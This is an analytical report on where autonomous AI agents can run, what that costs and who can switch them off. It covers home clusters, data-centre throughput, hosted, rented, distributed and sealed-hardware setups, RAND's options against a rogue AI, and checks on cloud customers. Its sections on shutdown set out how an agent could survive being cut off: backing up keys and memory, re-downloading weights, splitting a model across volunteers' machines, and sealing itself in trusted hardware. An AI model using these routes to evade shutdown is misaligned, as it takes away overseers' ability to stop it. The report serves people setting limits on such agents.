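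The cluster drew less than 450 watts, which an ordinary wall socket can supply. A million tokens would take 11 hours and about 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The machines would have cost about $40,000, and Weinbach, who had them on loan from Apple, thought buying them just to run the model made no sense when hosted services were cheaper.

Even Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, has run on four Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB of memory each. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes the test, by Alex Ziskind, who makes videos about AI hardware. He used a compressed version that took up 817 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter, compared with 1,561 GB for the version Moonshot AI published. MindStudio gives no test scores for the compressed version, so it is unclear how much of K3's ability it retains.

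Ziskind's cluster generated 14.7 tokens a second. It took about four hours to build the interface for a web application, while a hosted service using other models took about 15 minutes. MindStudio, which sells AI software, considers the two results comparable. At that speed, the cluster could generate at most 212,000 tokens in four hours, and a million-token task would take about 19 hours.

A single laptop can also run these models if it keeps most of the weights on disk and loads experts as the router picks them. Willison (2026) collected several such experiments in March. One person ran Kimi K2.5 on a 128 GB MacBook Pro at about 1.7 tokens a second. Another ran a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second.

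Disk speed limits how fast the model can run. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, which take up 16 GB at 4 bits each. Reading all of them from disk at 1.7 tokens a second would require 27 GB a second, several times what a laptop drive can deliver. Many of the weights must therefore have already been in memory, or the software must have used a more compressed copy.

| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | Time to write a million tokens |
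|---|---|---|---|
| Four Macs, 1.5 TB | Kimi K2 Thinking | 25 | 11 hours |
| Four Macs, 2 TB | Kimi K3, compressed | 14.7 | 19 hours |
| Four AMD desktops, 512 GB | Kimi K2.5, compressed | 8–9 | 31–35 hours |
| One laptop, weights on disk | Kimi K2.5 | 1.7 | 7 days |
| One iPhone, weights on disk | Qwen3.5 397B | 0.6 | 19 days |

These times leave out reading the prompt, which home clusters do slowly. AMD's cluster took four minutes to read a prompt of 16,384 tokens. At that rate, 100,000 tokens of source code would take about 24 minutes, though AMD's example setup accepts only 32,768 tokens at once. Ziskind's Macs read 238 tokens a second, or 100,000 tokens in 7 minutes. Each new file a coding agent opens adds more reading time.

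A four-machine cluster is therefore fast enough for one agent if slow output is acceptable. Running a model from disk works for a demonstration or a few short answers, but it is poorly suited to an agent that has to make repeated attempts at a task.

### Smaller models and dearer memory

Better small models reduce the memory an operator needs for a given level of ability, but the largest models still require a lot of memory, which has become harder to buy. Ziskind's Macs cost about $16,000 each, or $64,000 for the cluster. MindStudio reports that Apple has since discontinued that Mac model and that the price of any successor is unclear. Weinbach's cluster cost about $26 per gigabyte of memory in December 2025, and Ziskind's cost about $31. The machines had different specifications, so this is only weak evidence of a price rise.

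The newest giant model, M4, will not make home use any easier. The Chinese company MiniMax announced it on 3 December 2026 and gives its size as 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take about 1,370 GB. They would still take 800 GB if compressed as heavily as Ziskind's copy of K3.

M4 does save accelerator memory on the cache, because MiniMax moves most of it to solid-state disks and keeps only the most frequently used parts in the accelerator's own memory. While one layer is computing, the software predicts which parts the next layer will need and loads them, so the chip doesn't have to wait. MiniMax developed the method partly because high-speed memory is in short supply in China. The same method could help someone with a small machine keep a long record of an agent's work, but the model's weights would remain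 the main obstacle.

Nobody outside MiniMax can test M4 at home yet because its weights are not public. ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reports that MiniMax plans to publish them within weeks, and TrustList's *MiniMax M4* says that safety evaluations come first. Users quoted in Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026) consider the model too large for hobbyists. Some also complain that earlier MiniMax models did better on benchmarks than in real use.

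### How far open models trail

How soon a capability reaches home hardware depends first on how soon it reaches any open-weight model. Researchers disagree about how long it takes to reach an open-weight model, largely because they measure different things.

Open-weight models match proprietary models' benchmark scores a few months later. Raschka (2026) measured this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

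Some evidence suggests that the delay is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and tests the leading models of each on benchmarks from that era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first important reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the agent era. The paper concludes that the delay roughly halves with each era.

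Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and an open model that catches up with the first model of an era may still trail the best one available. Anthropic and OpenAI released a new model every 51 days on average during the agent era, so by the time an open model matched Opus 4.5, the two companies had probably released about three more.

The choice of benchmark can also create an apparent trend. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap between open and closed models on the Intelligence Index to zero on that date. When Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, he found that their average gap had stayed almost constant at just under 5 months. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was still three months behind by Raschka's count.

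The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, scored about as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that this was the gap in October 2026.

Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in spring 2026, argues that open models keep up with closed ones on the main benchmarks but, more importantly, can't work reliably as agents in unfamiliar situations. It estimates that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed laboratory's capability, and predicts that the best open models will fall further behind in general ability.

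Open models have improved since then, and Cloutier and colleagues consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of much of the coding and agent work that people pay Anthropic for. But they still use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for daily work, which supports the sceptics, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own combination of benchmarks. They attribute this preference partly to Anthropic's better harness and other products, and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work. Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on tasks that closely resemble those in the benchmark.

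The part of the difference that comes from the harness may not last, because an operator can give an open model a better harness without changing its weights. A model's unreliability in unfamiliar situations is harder to fix with a better harness.

These estimates also start counting when a company releases its model, whereas Interconnects counts from when a capability exists inside the laboratory, which can be much earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. The different starting points therefore explain some of the gap between the estimates of 3 and 18 months.

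Anyone who assumes that home users lack a dangerous capability should plan around the shorter estimates. An open-weight model could match a hosted model's capability three to seven months after it appears, if the skill resembles what benchmarks measure, as finding software flaws does. At first, the open-weight model will probably need a server or a costly cluster. A version that runs on a single graphics card comes later, but the wait may be short. Qwen3.7-Plus was one of Qwen's strongest models in May 2026, and by August the company's smaller 27-billion-parameter model had overtaken it on most coding and agent tests.

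## Estimating how many agents a data centre can run and what each costs

A home cluster runs one agent, or at most a few. A data centre can run thousands on a single copy of a model, and a simple division gives the number:

agents = total output tokens per second ÷ tokens per second each agent needs

An agent here is a stream, meaning one session that produces text without a break. The number a data centre can run depends on the chips, the model and especially the length of the prompts.

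### Agents per rack

Epoch AI estimated the total in May 2026 for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open-weight model, running on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. In its basic case, each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. The weights take 4 bits each, the cache takes 8 bits per number, and every user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

Each request uses about 1.5 milliseconds of the rack's arithmetic capacity, two thirds of it to read the prompt. The rack can therefore finish at most about 670 requests, or 670,000 output tokens, a second. It reaches that rate with a batch of roughly 870 simultaneous requests, and adding more slows each request without increasing the total output.

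A fuller calculation, which includes speculative decoding, gives a little over 600,000 tokens a second per rack. Epoch AI lowered this to 400,000 to account for inefficiencies it found in 111 real test runs. At 35 tokens a second per stream, a rack can run about 11,400 streams at once.

The correction is needed because the uncorrected formulas overestimated speed in those tests by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller at high throughput. But even the largest Kimi tests used far fewer than 72 chips, so the figure for a full rack is an extrapolation.

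Epoch AI chose 35 tokens a second as a rough minimum for a person waiting for an answer. In its spot checks, Moonshot AI's own service ran K2.6 at about that speed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ran at 40 to 45. An agent that works unattended can run more slowly. At 10 tokens a second, the same rack would run 40,000 streams, but their total output would be the same. Estimates of how many agents a data centre can run are comparable only if they assume the same speed.

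### Why long prompts reduce the number

Epoch AI repeated the calculation for longer prompts and scaled it up to all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 48,000 racks' worth. The last two columns show its totals divided by 35 tokens a second and by the number of racks.

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second, all racks | Streams, all racks | Streams per rack |
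|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 11,900 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 300 |

From the first row to the last, the prompt becomes 16 times as long and the number of streams falls by a factor of 40. Most of the fall comes from having 16 times as much text to read for the same 1,000 tokens of output. The rest comes from the extra computation that attention requires for a longer prompt.

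These chips, both from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. But the totals are calculated as if every chip ran this one model all day and none were used for training.

If each rack takes 150 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 100-megawatt data centre can power about 670 racks. Based on the same figures, those racks could run an estimated 8 million streams with 8,000-token prompts, but only 200,000 with 128,000-token prompts.

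Real coding agents often send prompts near the long end of the table's range. For *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) recorded 393 Claude Code sessions at the research firm SemiAnalysis and replayed them on various chips. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request had 88,000 input tokens, and one in ten had more than 272,000. The median answer had 413 tokens. Prompts in other collections of agent work average only 25,000 to 27,000 tokens, so an assessor should measure the agents in question before choosing a row.

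### What caching changes

Epoch AI's model treats every request as new, whereas a server that keeps an agent's cache only has to process the latest addition to the prompt. Moonshot AI reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work on its service comes from the cache.

Caching saves arithmetic, but the server still needs memory to hold the old text and bandwidth to read it. K2.6's cache takes about 35 KB per token, or 4.5 GB for 128,000 tokens. Writing 35 tokens a second means reading the whole cache 35 times a second. At the 30% of peak bandwidth that Epoch AI found in practice, a GB200 rack could do this for about 1,000 agents, even if caching removed all the work of reading prompts. Speculative decoding would raise that limit, but at about 2,900 agents the caches would fill the rack's memory. Caching could therefore increase the 300 streams in the last row several times, but not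 to nearly 11,400.

An agent also takes up memory while it isn't writing. If it spends ten minutes waiting for a software test, the server has to keep the agent's cache, move it to cheaper memory or discard it. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) explains that a system that discards the cache has to read the prompt again, which adds delay and cost.

Tests by Quilici and colleagues show how much memory capacity matters. A setup with eight B300 chips ran 384 agent sessions at once and found 91% of their input in the chips' own memory. With B200 chips and only 196 sessions, the share fell to 73%, and the system fetched nearly 20% more from the server's ordinary memory. A B300 has only 50% more memory than a B200, but the weights take up the same space on both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights need about 800 GB at 4 bits, which leaves 1,500 GB free on eight B300s and about 740 GB on eight B200s.

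The 384 sessions are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's streams. The test sets the number of sessions and measures the resulting speed, and each session includes the pauses in the original recording.

Poor software can waste most of the benefit of caching. In one test with another model, MiniMax M3, the cache could have supplied 96% of the input but supplied only 29%. Each group of chips kept its own cache, so when a session was sent to a group that didn't hold its cache, the system had to reread up to 300,000 tokens.

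### Agents per megawatt

Electricity limits many data centres more than floor space or money, so some buyers now compare hardware by the number of agents it can run per megawatt. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark for this, which replays recordings of agents fixing problems in public software projects, with up to 200 steps per session and an average of 27,000 input tokens per request. The benchmark doubles the number of simulated agents until the system misses a speed target, then searches between the last two values to find the maximum.

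For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the speed targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. At each target, 75% of requests must reach that speed, and 95% must receive their first token within 10, 5 or 3 seconds respectively. Every system can support more agents at 20 tokens a second than at 180, so a figure for agents per megawatt means little without its speed target.

In the first results, from June 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran far more agents per megawatt than its previous generation, Hopper, and full racks did better than single servers. Part of the difference may come from software tuning, because Nvidia tuned its B300 and GB300 systems, while Artificial Analysis set up the older Nvidia H200 and AMD's competing chip. When running MiniMax M3, however, Quilici and colleagues got more output per dollar from single servers than from racks.

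The benchmark counts only the power the accelerators draw. Processors, network equipment and cooling also use power, so a whole data centre runs fewer agents per megawatt than the benchmark indicates.

Agents can cost less to serve when nobody is waiting for them. Quilici and colleagues describe a software change that made the system write for longer between reading prompts. Output rose by 141%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. That is too long for a person at a keyboard but matters little for an agent working overnight.

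### Streams and workers

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that if all the high-bandwidth memory made from 2025 through 2027 went into accelerators, the world's chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of continuously running agents using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent running continuously works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so they equate the 1.9 billion agents with 8 billion people working full-time.

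This comparison counts only hours. An agent writes much faster than a person but may spend hours on a wrong approach. Agents also often start short-lived sub-agents for parts of a task, so several streams may belong to one piece of work. A stream that runs all day at 35 tokens a second writes 3 million tokens, which is an unusual amount. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees used about 1 million output tokens a day each in a month when the company encouraged heavy use of AI tools.

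For someone setting limits, the number of streams is most useful as an upper bound on how many copies of an agent could run at once. It is a poor measure of how much those copies would accomplish.

### The cost of one agent for a day

An operator who uses a hosted model pays for tokens instead of hardware. At launch, Moonshot AI charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, $3 per million input tokens that weren't in the cache and $0.30 per million that were. Take an agent that writes 35 tokens a second all day, with 25 input tokens for every output token and 90% of the input in the cache:

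- Output: 3.02 million tokens, $45
- Cached input: 68 million tokens, $20
- New input: 7.6 million tokens, $23

The total is about $88 a day, or $32,000 a year. The new tenth of the input costs more than the cached nine tenths.

To pay for itself, the agent has to earn $88 a day, which is $3.69 an hour or $29 for every million tokens it writes. If each attempt at a job takes a million tokens and one in three succeeds, the agent has to charge at least $88 per successful job. Servers, paid tools and transaction fees cost extra. The blogging agent that earned about $200 in a week would have covered less than a third of this cost. If its income had stayed the same, it could have broken even by writing for under eight hours a day.

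The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| None | $88 |
| The agent writes a quarter of the time and waits for tools otherwise | $22 |
| All prices halve | $44 |
| 95% of input cached | $78 |
| Half of input cached | $170 |
| Nothing cached | $272 |
| 128 input tokens per output token, 90% cached | $266 |
| 213 input tokens per output token, 95% cached | $326 |

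The last row uses the ratio of the median request length to the median answer length in the SemiAnalysis recordings. An agent with such long prompts and short answers probably spends much of its day waiting for tools. Its bill depends more on the tokens it uses than on the hours it is switched on, so the actual amount should be well below $326.

Prices also differ between models. K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. Stewart (2026) reports in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that AI prices for a given level of ability are falling faster than those of any earlier transformative technology. An agent that loses money today may profit from the same work next year, unless competing agents have pushed down what customers pay.

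These sums are small for an established company. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough to run three of the agents in the example around the clock. But running costs seriously limit an agent that has to support itself, and an operator who wants thousands of copies, since every thousand would cost $88,000 a day.

### How fast capacity is growing

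Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, November 2026). The larger figure uses an index from *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Agents depend heavily on memory and these links, and newer chips have improved both quickly. A rule that counts only operations per second would therefore underestimate how fast the possible number of agents is rising.

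The number of agents may not rise by the same factor, because each agent will use more capacity if developers run larger models or prompts keep getting longer.

Demand may be growing even faster. In May, Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed, both by Google and worldwide, had been growing about tenfold a year. These counts probably exaggerate the growth in demand for hardware, because they include cached input, which takes little computation to process. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, used 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for people, and that most of the agents' tokens were text they had already processed. Even so, Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026, updated in November) reports that demand for AI chips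 still exceeds supply.

The shortage may not last. Li and Bye are unsure whether demand will grow fast enough to use all the hardware companies are building, and a surplus would make agents cheaper to run.

### Who holds the chips

A few companies own much of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the total at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the computing power in operation, but they rented most of it from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the total. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and older kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

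In the November issue of the same newsletter, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. US rules could therefore cover most of this hardware, but the remaining 28% is more than enough for a determined operator. By Epoch AI's figures, even 1% of the Blackwell racks could run about 140,000 streams with 128,000-token prompts.

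The largest developers are reserving more of the supply. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. By the third quarter, it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Agents without a contract

A customer with a long-term contract has chips reserved at an agreed price, while an agent that buys tokens or rents machines as needed has to take whatever is left at the current price. Hourly prices for accelerators rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a provider raised its token prices by the same percentage, the agent in the example would cost $115 a day instead of $88. If it earned $100 a day, its $12 daily profit would become a $15 loss.

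Providers can also ration the use of their models. Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at busy hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. An agent that nobody is waiting for can easily work at night instead, so this kind of rationing restricts it less than it restricts a person. A strict daily quota is harder to avoid, and an agent that depends on one provider may have to stop until the next day.

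Many agents can also switch to a smaller model, which Epoch AI expects ordinary users to do if large models become too expensive. Agents are most exposed to a shortage if they need the strongest models, have no operator to cover their losses and can't wait for prices to fall.

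## Comparing the places a model can run and who can switch it off

High prices alone won't stop an agent whose operator covers its losses, so someone has to cut off a resource it uses. The model is the obvious target, and who can cut off access to it depends on where the model runs.

A developer can run the model on its own service. An operator can download open weights and run them on a rented server, a single private machine or a local cluster. Strangers can also connect their computers over the internet and each run part of the model.

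The times in the table are rough estimates, measured from when someone decides to act. Deciding can take much longer, as it did with the MJ Rathbun agent.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the weights | Who can see the traffic | Who can stop it, and how fast | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | The developer | The developer sees every prompt and answer | The developer, in seconds | The model, but not its files, accounts or money |
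| Rented server | The operator, and anyone else who downloads them | The cloud company sees which addresses the agent contacts | The operator or the cloud company, in minutes | The model and any work not saved elsewhere |
| One private machine | The same | The internet provider sees which addresses the agent contacts | The owner, at once; anyone else has to find and reach the machine | Everything without a backup |
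| Local cluster | The same | The same | The same, and switching off one machine is usually enough | The model, until the owner replaces the missing machine |
| Split across the internet | Each volunteer holds some layers | Each volunteer handles the numbers passing through its layers | Whoever controls the agent's own computer, at once; no single volunteer | A few seconds if one volunteer leaves; the model if nobody holds some layer |

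### Hosted models

A developer that hosts its own model also issues the accounts, so it can cut off an agent by itself. The harness sends a new request at every step, so once the developer closes the account, the agent can't take another step with that model. The developer can also act less drastically by lowering a customer's usage limit or withdrawing the service from a region. Anthropic already sets usage quotas and limits its service to a list of supported countries.

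Anthropic is also introducing identity checks for a few uses of its models, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*, and customers may be checked during routine reviews too. A person needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and a phone, since the check may include a live selfie. Scans, photocopies and digital IDs don't count. A business must give its legal name, address and registration number, and its representative needs the same kind of ID and a phone.

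These requirements are harder for software to meet than a CAPTCHA, but a person can pass the check and then let an agent use the account. The check is therefore most useful for tracing the person behind an account. Persona, a contractor, keeps the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, such as when a customer appeals a ban.

Anthropic's age check leaves much less information for tracing a customer. *Age assurance on Claude* explains that another contractor, Yoti, estimates the customer's age from a selfie or reads it from an ID, then deletes the images. Anthropic learns only whether the customer passed. The company may also ask a customer to verify a payment method. According to *Why am I being asked to verify my payment method*, the customer can postpone this request for 24 hours by clicking "Remind me later", so the check need not stop them immediately.

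An operator whose agent loses access to a hosted model can connect it to another. The operator loses more by switching if the old model was better than any they can still get. If it was an open-weight model, they may lose almost nothing, because many companies offer the same one. Some of these companies don't ask who is buying. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) gives the example of Venice.ai, which sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Such a company can switch off its whole service, but it can't easily refuse a particular customer, because it has no way to recognise them.

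### Rented servers and private machines

When an operator rents a server, the prompts and answers normally stay on that server, so the cloud company has less evidence of what the agent is doing than a model developer would. The cloud company can still end the rental, however much money the agent has.

An agent can prepare for being switched off by keeping copies of its keys, instructions and memory elsewhere. It doesn't need to copy the weights, because it can download them again. At one gigabit a second, the 17 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B takes just over two minutes to download, while Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours and then needs a server with eight of the newest accelerators. Cloud companies therefore have a much better chance of removing copies faster than new ones appear when the agent depends on a very large model.

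Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make self-sustaining agents rarer but can't rule them out, since an agent can spread across companies and countries. They are probably right that control can't rule them out, but they also acknowledge that fully independent agents don't exist yet. Making self-sustaining agents rare and short-lived would be a considerable success for someone setting limits.

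When an agent runs on a private machine, no cloud company can intervene. The owner can switch the machine off, but an outsider first has to find it and then get into the building or persuade the owner. An internet provider can confine the agent to the machine by cutting its connection. Chips that could be disabled remotely would give outsiders another way to stop the agent.

A local cluster gives its owner the same control but is less reliable, because each machine holds part of the model. If one machine stops, the model stops too, unless the others have enough spare memory to take over that part. Electricity use is unlikely to reveal a cluster small enough to run from an ordinary wall socket.

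### Splitting a model across the internet

People who can't afford a cluster can pool computers they already own. Petals, a system that researchers introduced in 2022, showed that this works even for a model with 176 billion parameters. It goes through the following steps:

1. The user's computer, called the client, looks for a chain of servers that together hold all the model's layers, as *Petals* (2022) describes.
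2. The client turns the latest token into a list of numbers and sends it to the first server.
3. That server runs its layers, adds to its own part of the KV cache and sends the resulting numbers to the next server.
4. The last server returns its result to the client, which picks the next token.
5. The client repeats steps 2 to 4 for every token.

Each server holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. The client needs very little of the model. For the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, the client held less than 3% of the weights.

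The numbers have to cross the internet once per stage for every token, so the delay sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ 1 ÷ (stages × delay per stage)

With eight stages at 50 milliseconds each, every token takes at least 0.4 seconds, even without counting the time the servers spend calculating. One stream produces at most 2.5 tokens a second, so a million tokens take more than four and a half days.

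Many streams can share the same servers, because a server can work on one stream's numbers while another's are travelling. A hundred streams could together produce up to 250 tokens a second if the servers and connections kept up, but each would still produce only 2.5. Sharing therefore helps an operator with many separate tasks much more than an operator with one long task.

Measured speeds for single streams have been about this low. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.83 tokens a second for BLOOM running on 14 servers in Europe and North America. In these tests, speed depended much more on network delay than on bandwidth.

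Connection capacity matters more when a model handles many requests at once. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) split a 30-billion-parameter Llama model across three gaming cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania and ran 32 requests at once. Network transfer took 57% of the time, compared with 18% when the machines were in one data centre. Their system, BloomBee, compresses data before sending it and keeps the cards busy during transfers. Over simulated connections of 20 megabits a second, similar to a slow home connection, it produced 67 tokens a second, or about 2 for each of the 32 requests.

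Distance reduces total output too. *DeServe* (2025) reports a 58% drop when an ordinary program for running models was used across machines in different parts of the United States. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to use as few stages as possible and to keep each chain within one region. The system completed up to 3.6 times as many requests as a competing one in a test on seven gaming cards in separate data centres, about 10 milliseconds apart. A delay of 10 milliseconds would raise the ceiling for eight stages from 2.5 to 12.5 tokens a second.

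Speculative decoding can also raise the ceiling, because the servers check several guessed tokens in one trip. In the formula from Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, the time for k tokens falls from

k × (computing time + network delay)

to

k × computing time + network delay

If four guesses were right on every trip, the ceiling in the eight-stage example would rise to 10 tokens a second. Song and colleagues measured speeds up to 2.6 times higher, but their machines had 100-gigabit data-centre links. Chen and colleagues found that BloomBee did better without speculation at 500 megabits a second or less, because sending the extra guesses for 32 requests took more time than speculation saved. A single agent sends far less data, so speculation should help it more.

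These experiments leave out the long prompts that agents use. Chen and colleagues mostly tested 128 tokens, and Borzunov and colleagues tested no more than 2,048. In the three-state test, each token required about 13 KB per transfer. At that rate, a prompt of 100,000 tokens would require 1.3 GB and take over two minutes to cross the slower of the two connections. With caching, the servers have to make this transfer only once, unless one of them leaves and its replacement has to rebuild the cache.

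Splitting is also least practical for the largest models, the ones people most need to split. Kimi K3's weights would fill at least 49 gaming cards with 32 GB each. If each card were a separate stage that added a delay of 50 milliseconds, one token would take almost 2.5 seconds and a million tokens about four weeks. Four volunteers with 512 GB machines could hold the same weights in four stages and generate at most 5 tokens a second, but few people own such machines. A 27-billion-parameter model fits on one good card, so there is no reason to split it.

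No single volunteer can stop the model, which is a great advantage for an agent. The Petals client keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage. If a server disappears, the client finds another with the same layers and uses the copy to rebuild the lost cache. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a smaller model by making 1% of transfers fail. Petals slowed from 11.4 to 3.4 tokens a second, while a system that restarted after every failure slowed from 17.1 to 0.18.

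To stop the model, someone would have to remove every server that holds a particular layer before other servers could take that layer over. Stopping the agent is much easier because its harness still runs on an ordinary client computer. Whoever switches off that computer stops the agent, even though the volunteers' servers keep running the model for everyone else.

### Agents in sealed hardware

An operator can also protect an agent from the owner of the machine it runs on by placing it in a trusted execution environment. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists its protections: the processor checks the program before starting it, hides the program's memory from the rest of the machine, encrypts what the program stores, and protects the channels through which it receives input. The machine's owner therefore can't read the agent's keys or change its instructions. The processor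 can also produce a remote attestation, a signed statement that lets outsiders verify that a particular program is running unaltered.

These protections depend on the processor's manufacturer, so anyone who relies on such an agent has to trust that company, as *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) acknowledges.

Some papers go further and describe sealed agents as unstoppable. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* argues that responsibility is divided among model providers, chip makers, computing networks and holders of digital tokens, none of whom can see inside the agent or stop it. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* cites Spore.fun, an experiment with agents on sealed machines, as evidence that agents can already operate without any human being able to stop them.

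Both are right that nobody can reach in, but the machine's owner can still cut the power, disconnect the network or delete the encrypted files. If those files held the only copy of the agent's keys, deleting the files also means that any digital money the keys controlled is lost for good.

Sealing removes the options short of switching the agent off. The owner of an ordinary server could look for evidence of harm, remove one bad instruction or save a copy for investigators. With a sealed agent, the owner must decide whether to shut it down without knowing what it is doing, and a company with many paying customers may hesitate to do so.

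An agent can keep its harness and keys in a sealed processor while the model runs elsewhere, on a service such as Venice.ai that sells inference. The service can cut the agent off, and it can read the prompts unless it also uses sealed hardware. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* cites research on extending the same protection to accelerators, which would let the model run on sealed hardware too.

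The comparison with blockchains in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* also has limits. In 2016, stopping a single program, The DAO, on a public blockchain took a disputed change to the entire network, because thousands of computers kept identical records. But an agent's model runs on only a few machines at a time, although its money and records may remain on a blockchain long after the model has stopped.

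### When no operator cooperates

If the operator is missing or refuses to act, a cloud company, internet provider or power company can still cut the agent off. This works when someone knows where the agent is running and it runs in only a few places.

Vermeer (2025) considered a far worse case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND. In his scenario, an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens imminent catastrophe. He examined three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

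The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, since ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and data centres may weaken it more. The attack could also cripple the power grid people would need to respond, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike.

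Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but hospitals, banks, utilities and emergency services depend on it. It would also be very hard, because the internet has more than a thousand exchange points where networks meet, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and satellite and private connections. Vermeer considers disrupting the systems that direct traffic more feasible than cutting the physical links, but a capable AI might find ways around the disruption. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, because copies on private machines could keep running and people would have to coordinate removing them without the internet.

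The remaining option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other two measures, and they could use whole data centres while the rogue AI was limited to whatever computers it could get access to. But they are highly speculative. A program with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control, and restrictions that prevented this might make it too weak.

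Governments would also have to work out who or what was behind an attack. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Finding out who or what was responsible emerged as one of their main needs, because the international response depended on it. A government that mistakes an agent with no operator for another country's weapon may threaten the country whose help it needs to shut the agent down.

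Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, so preventing such a crisis is essential. He also recommends that countries plan together beforehand. His study does not cover local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, but he expects them to do less harm where the targets are known. Countries that had already agreed on who would act, and where, could take many such measures at once.

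## Checking who rents computing power

A cloud company can end a rental in minutes, but first somebody has to trace the agent to one of its customers. The company may know very little about that customer. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked what information cloud companies collect before opening an account. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, reports that the answers had little in common beyond an email address and a payment method. Neither necessarily identifies the person who controls the account.

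Know-your-customer checks, which banks have long carried out, would make cloud companies find out more about who rents their computing power. US officials and lawmakers have mostly aimed such checks at foreign hackers and Chinese AI developers, so a given rule might not cover an autonomous agent.

### How a check works

A full check has five steps. The 2024 proposal, which applies to companies that rent out servers and storage, shows what most of them involve:

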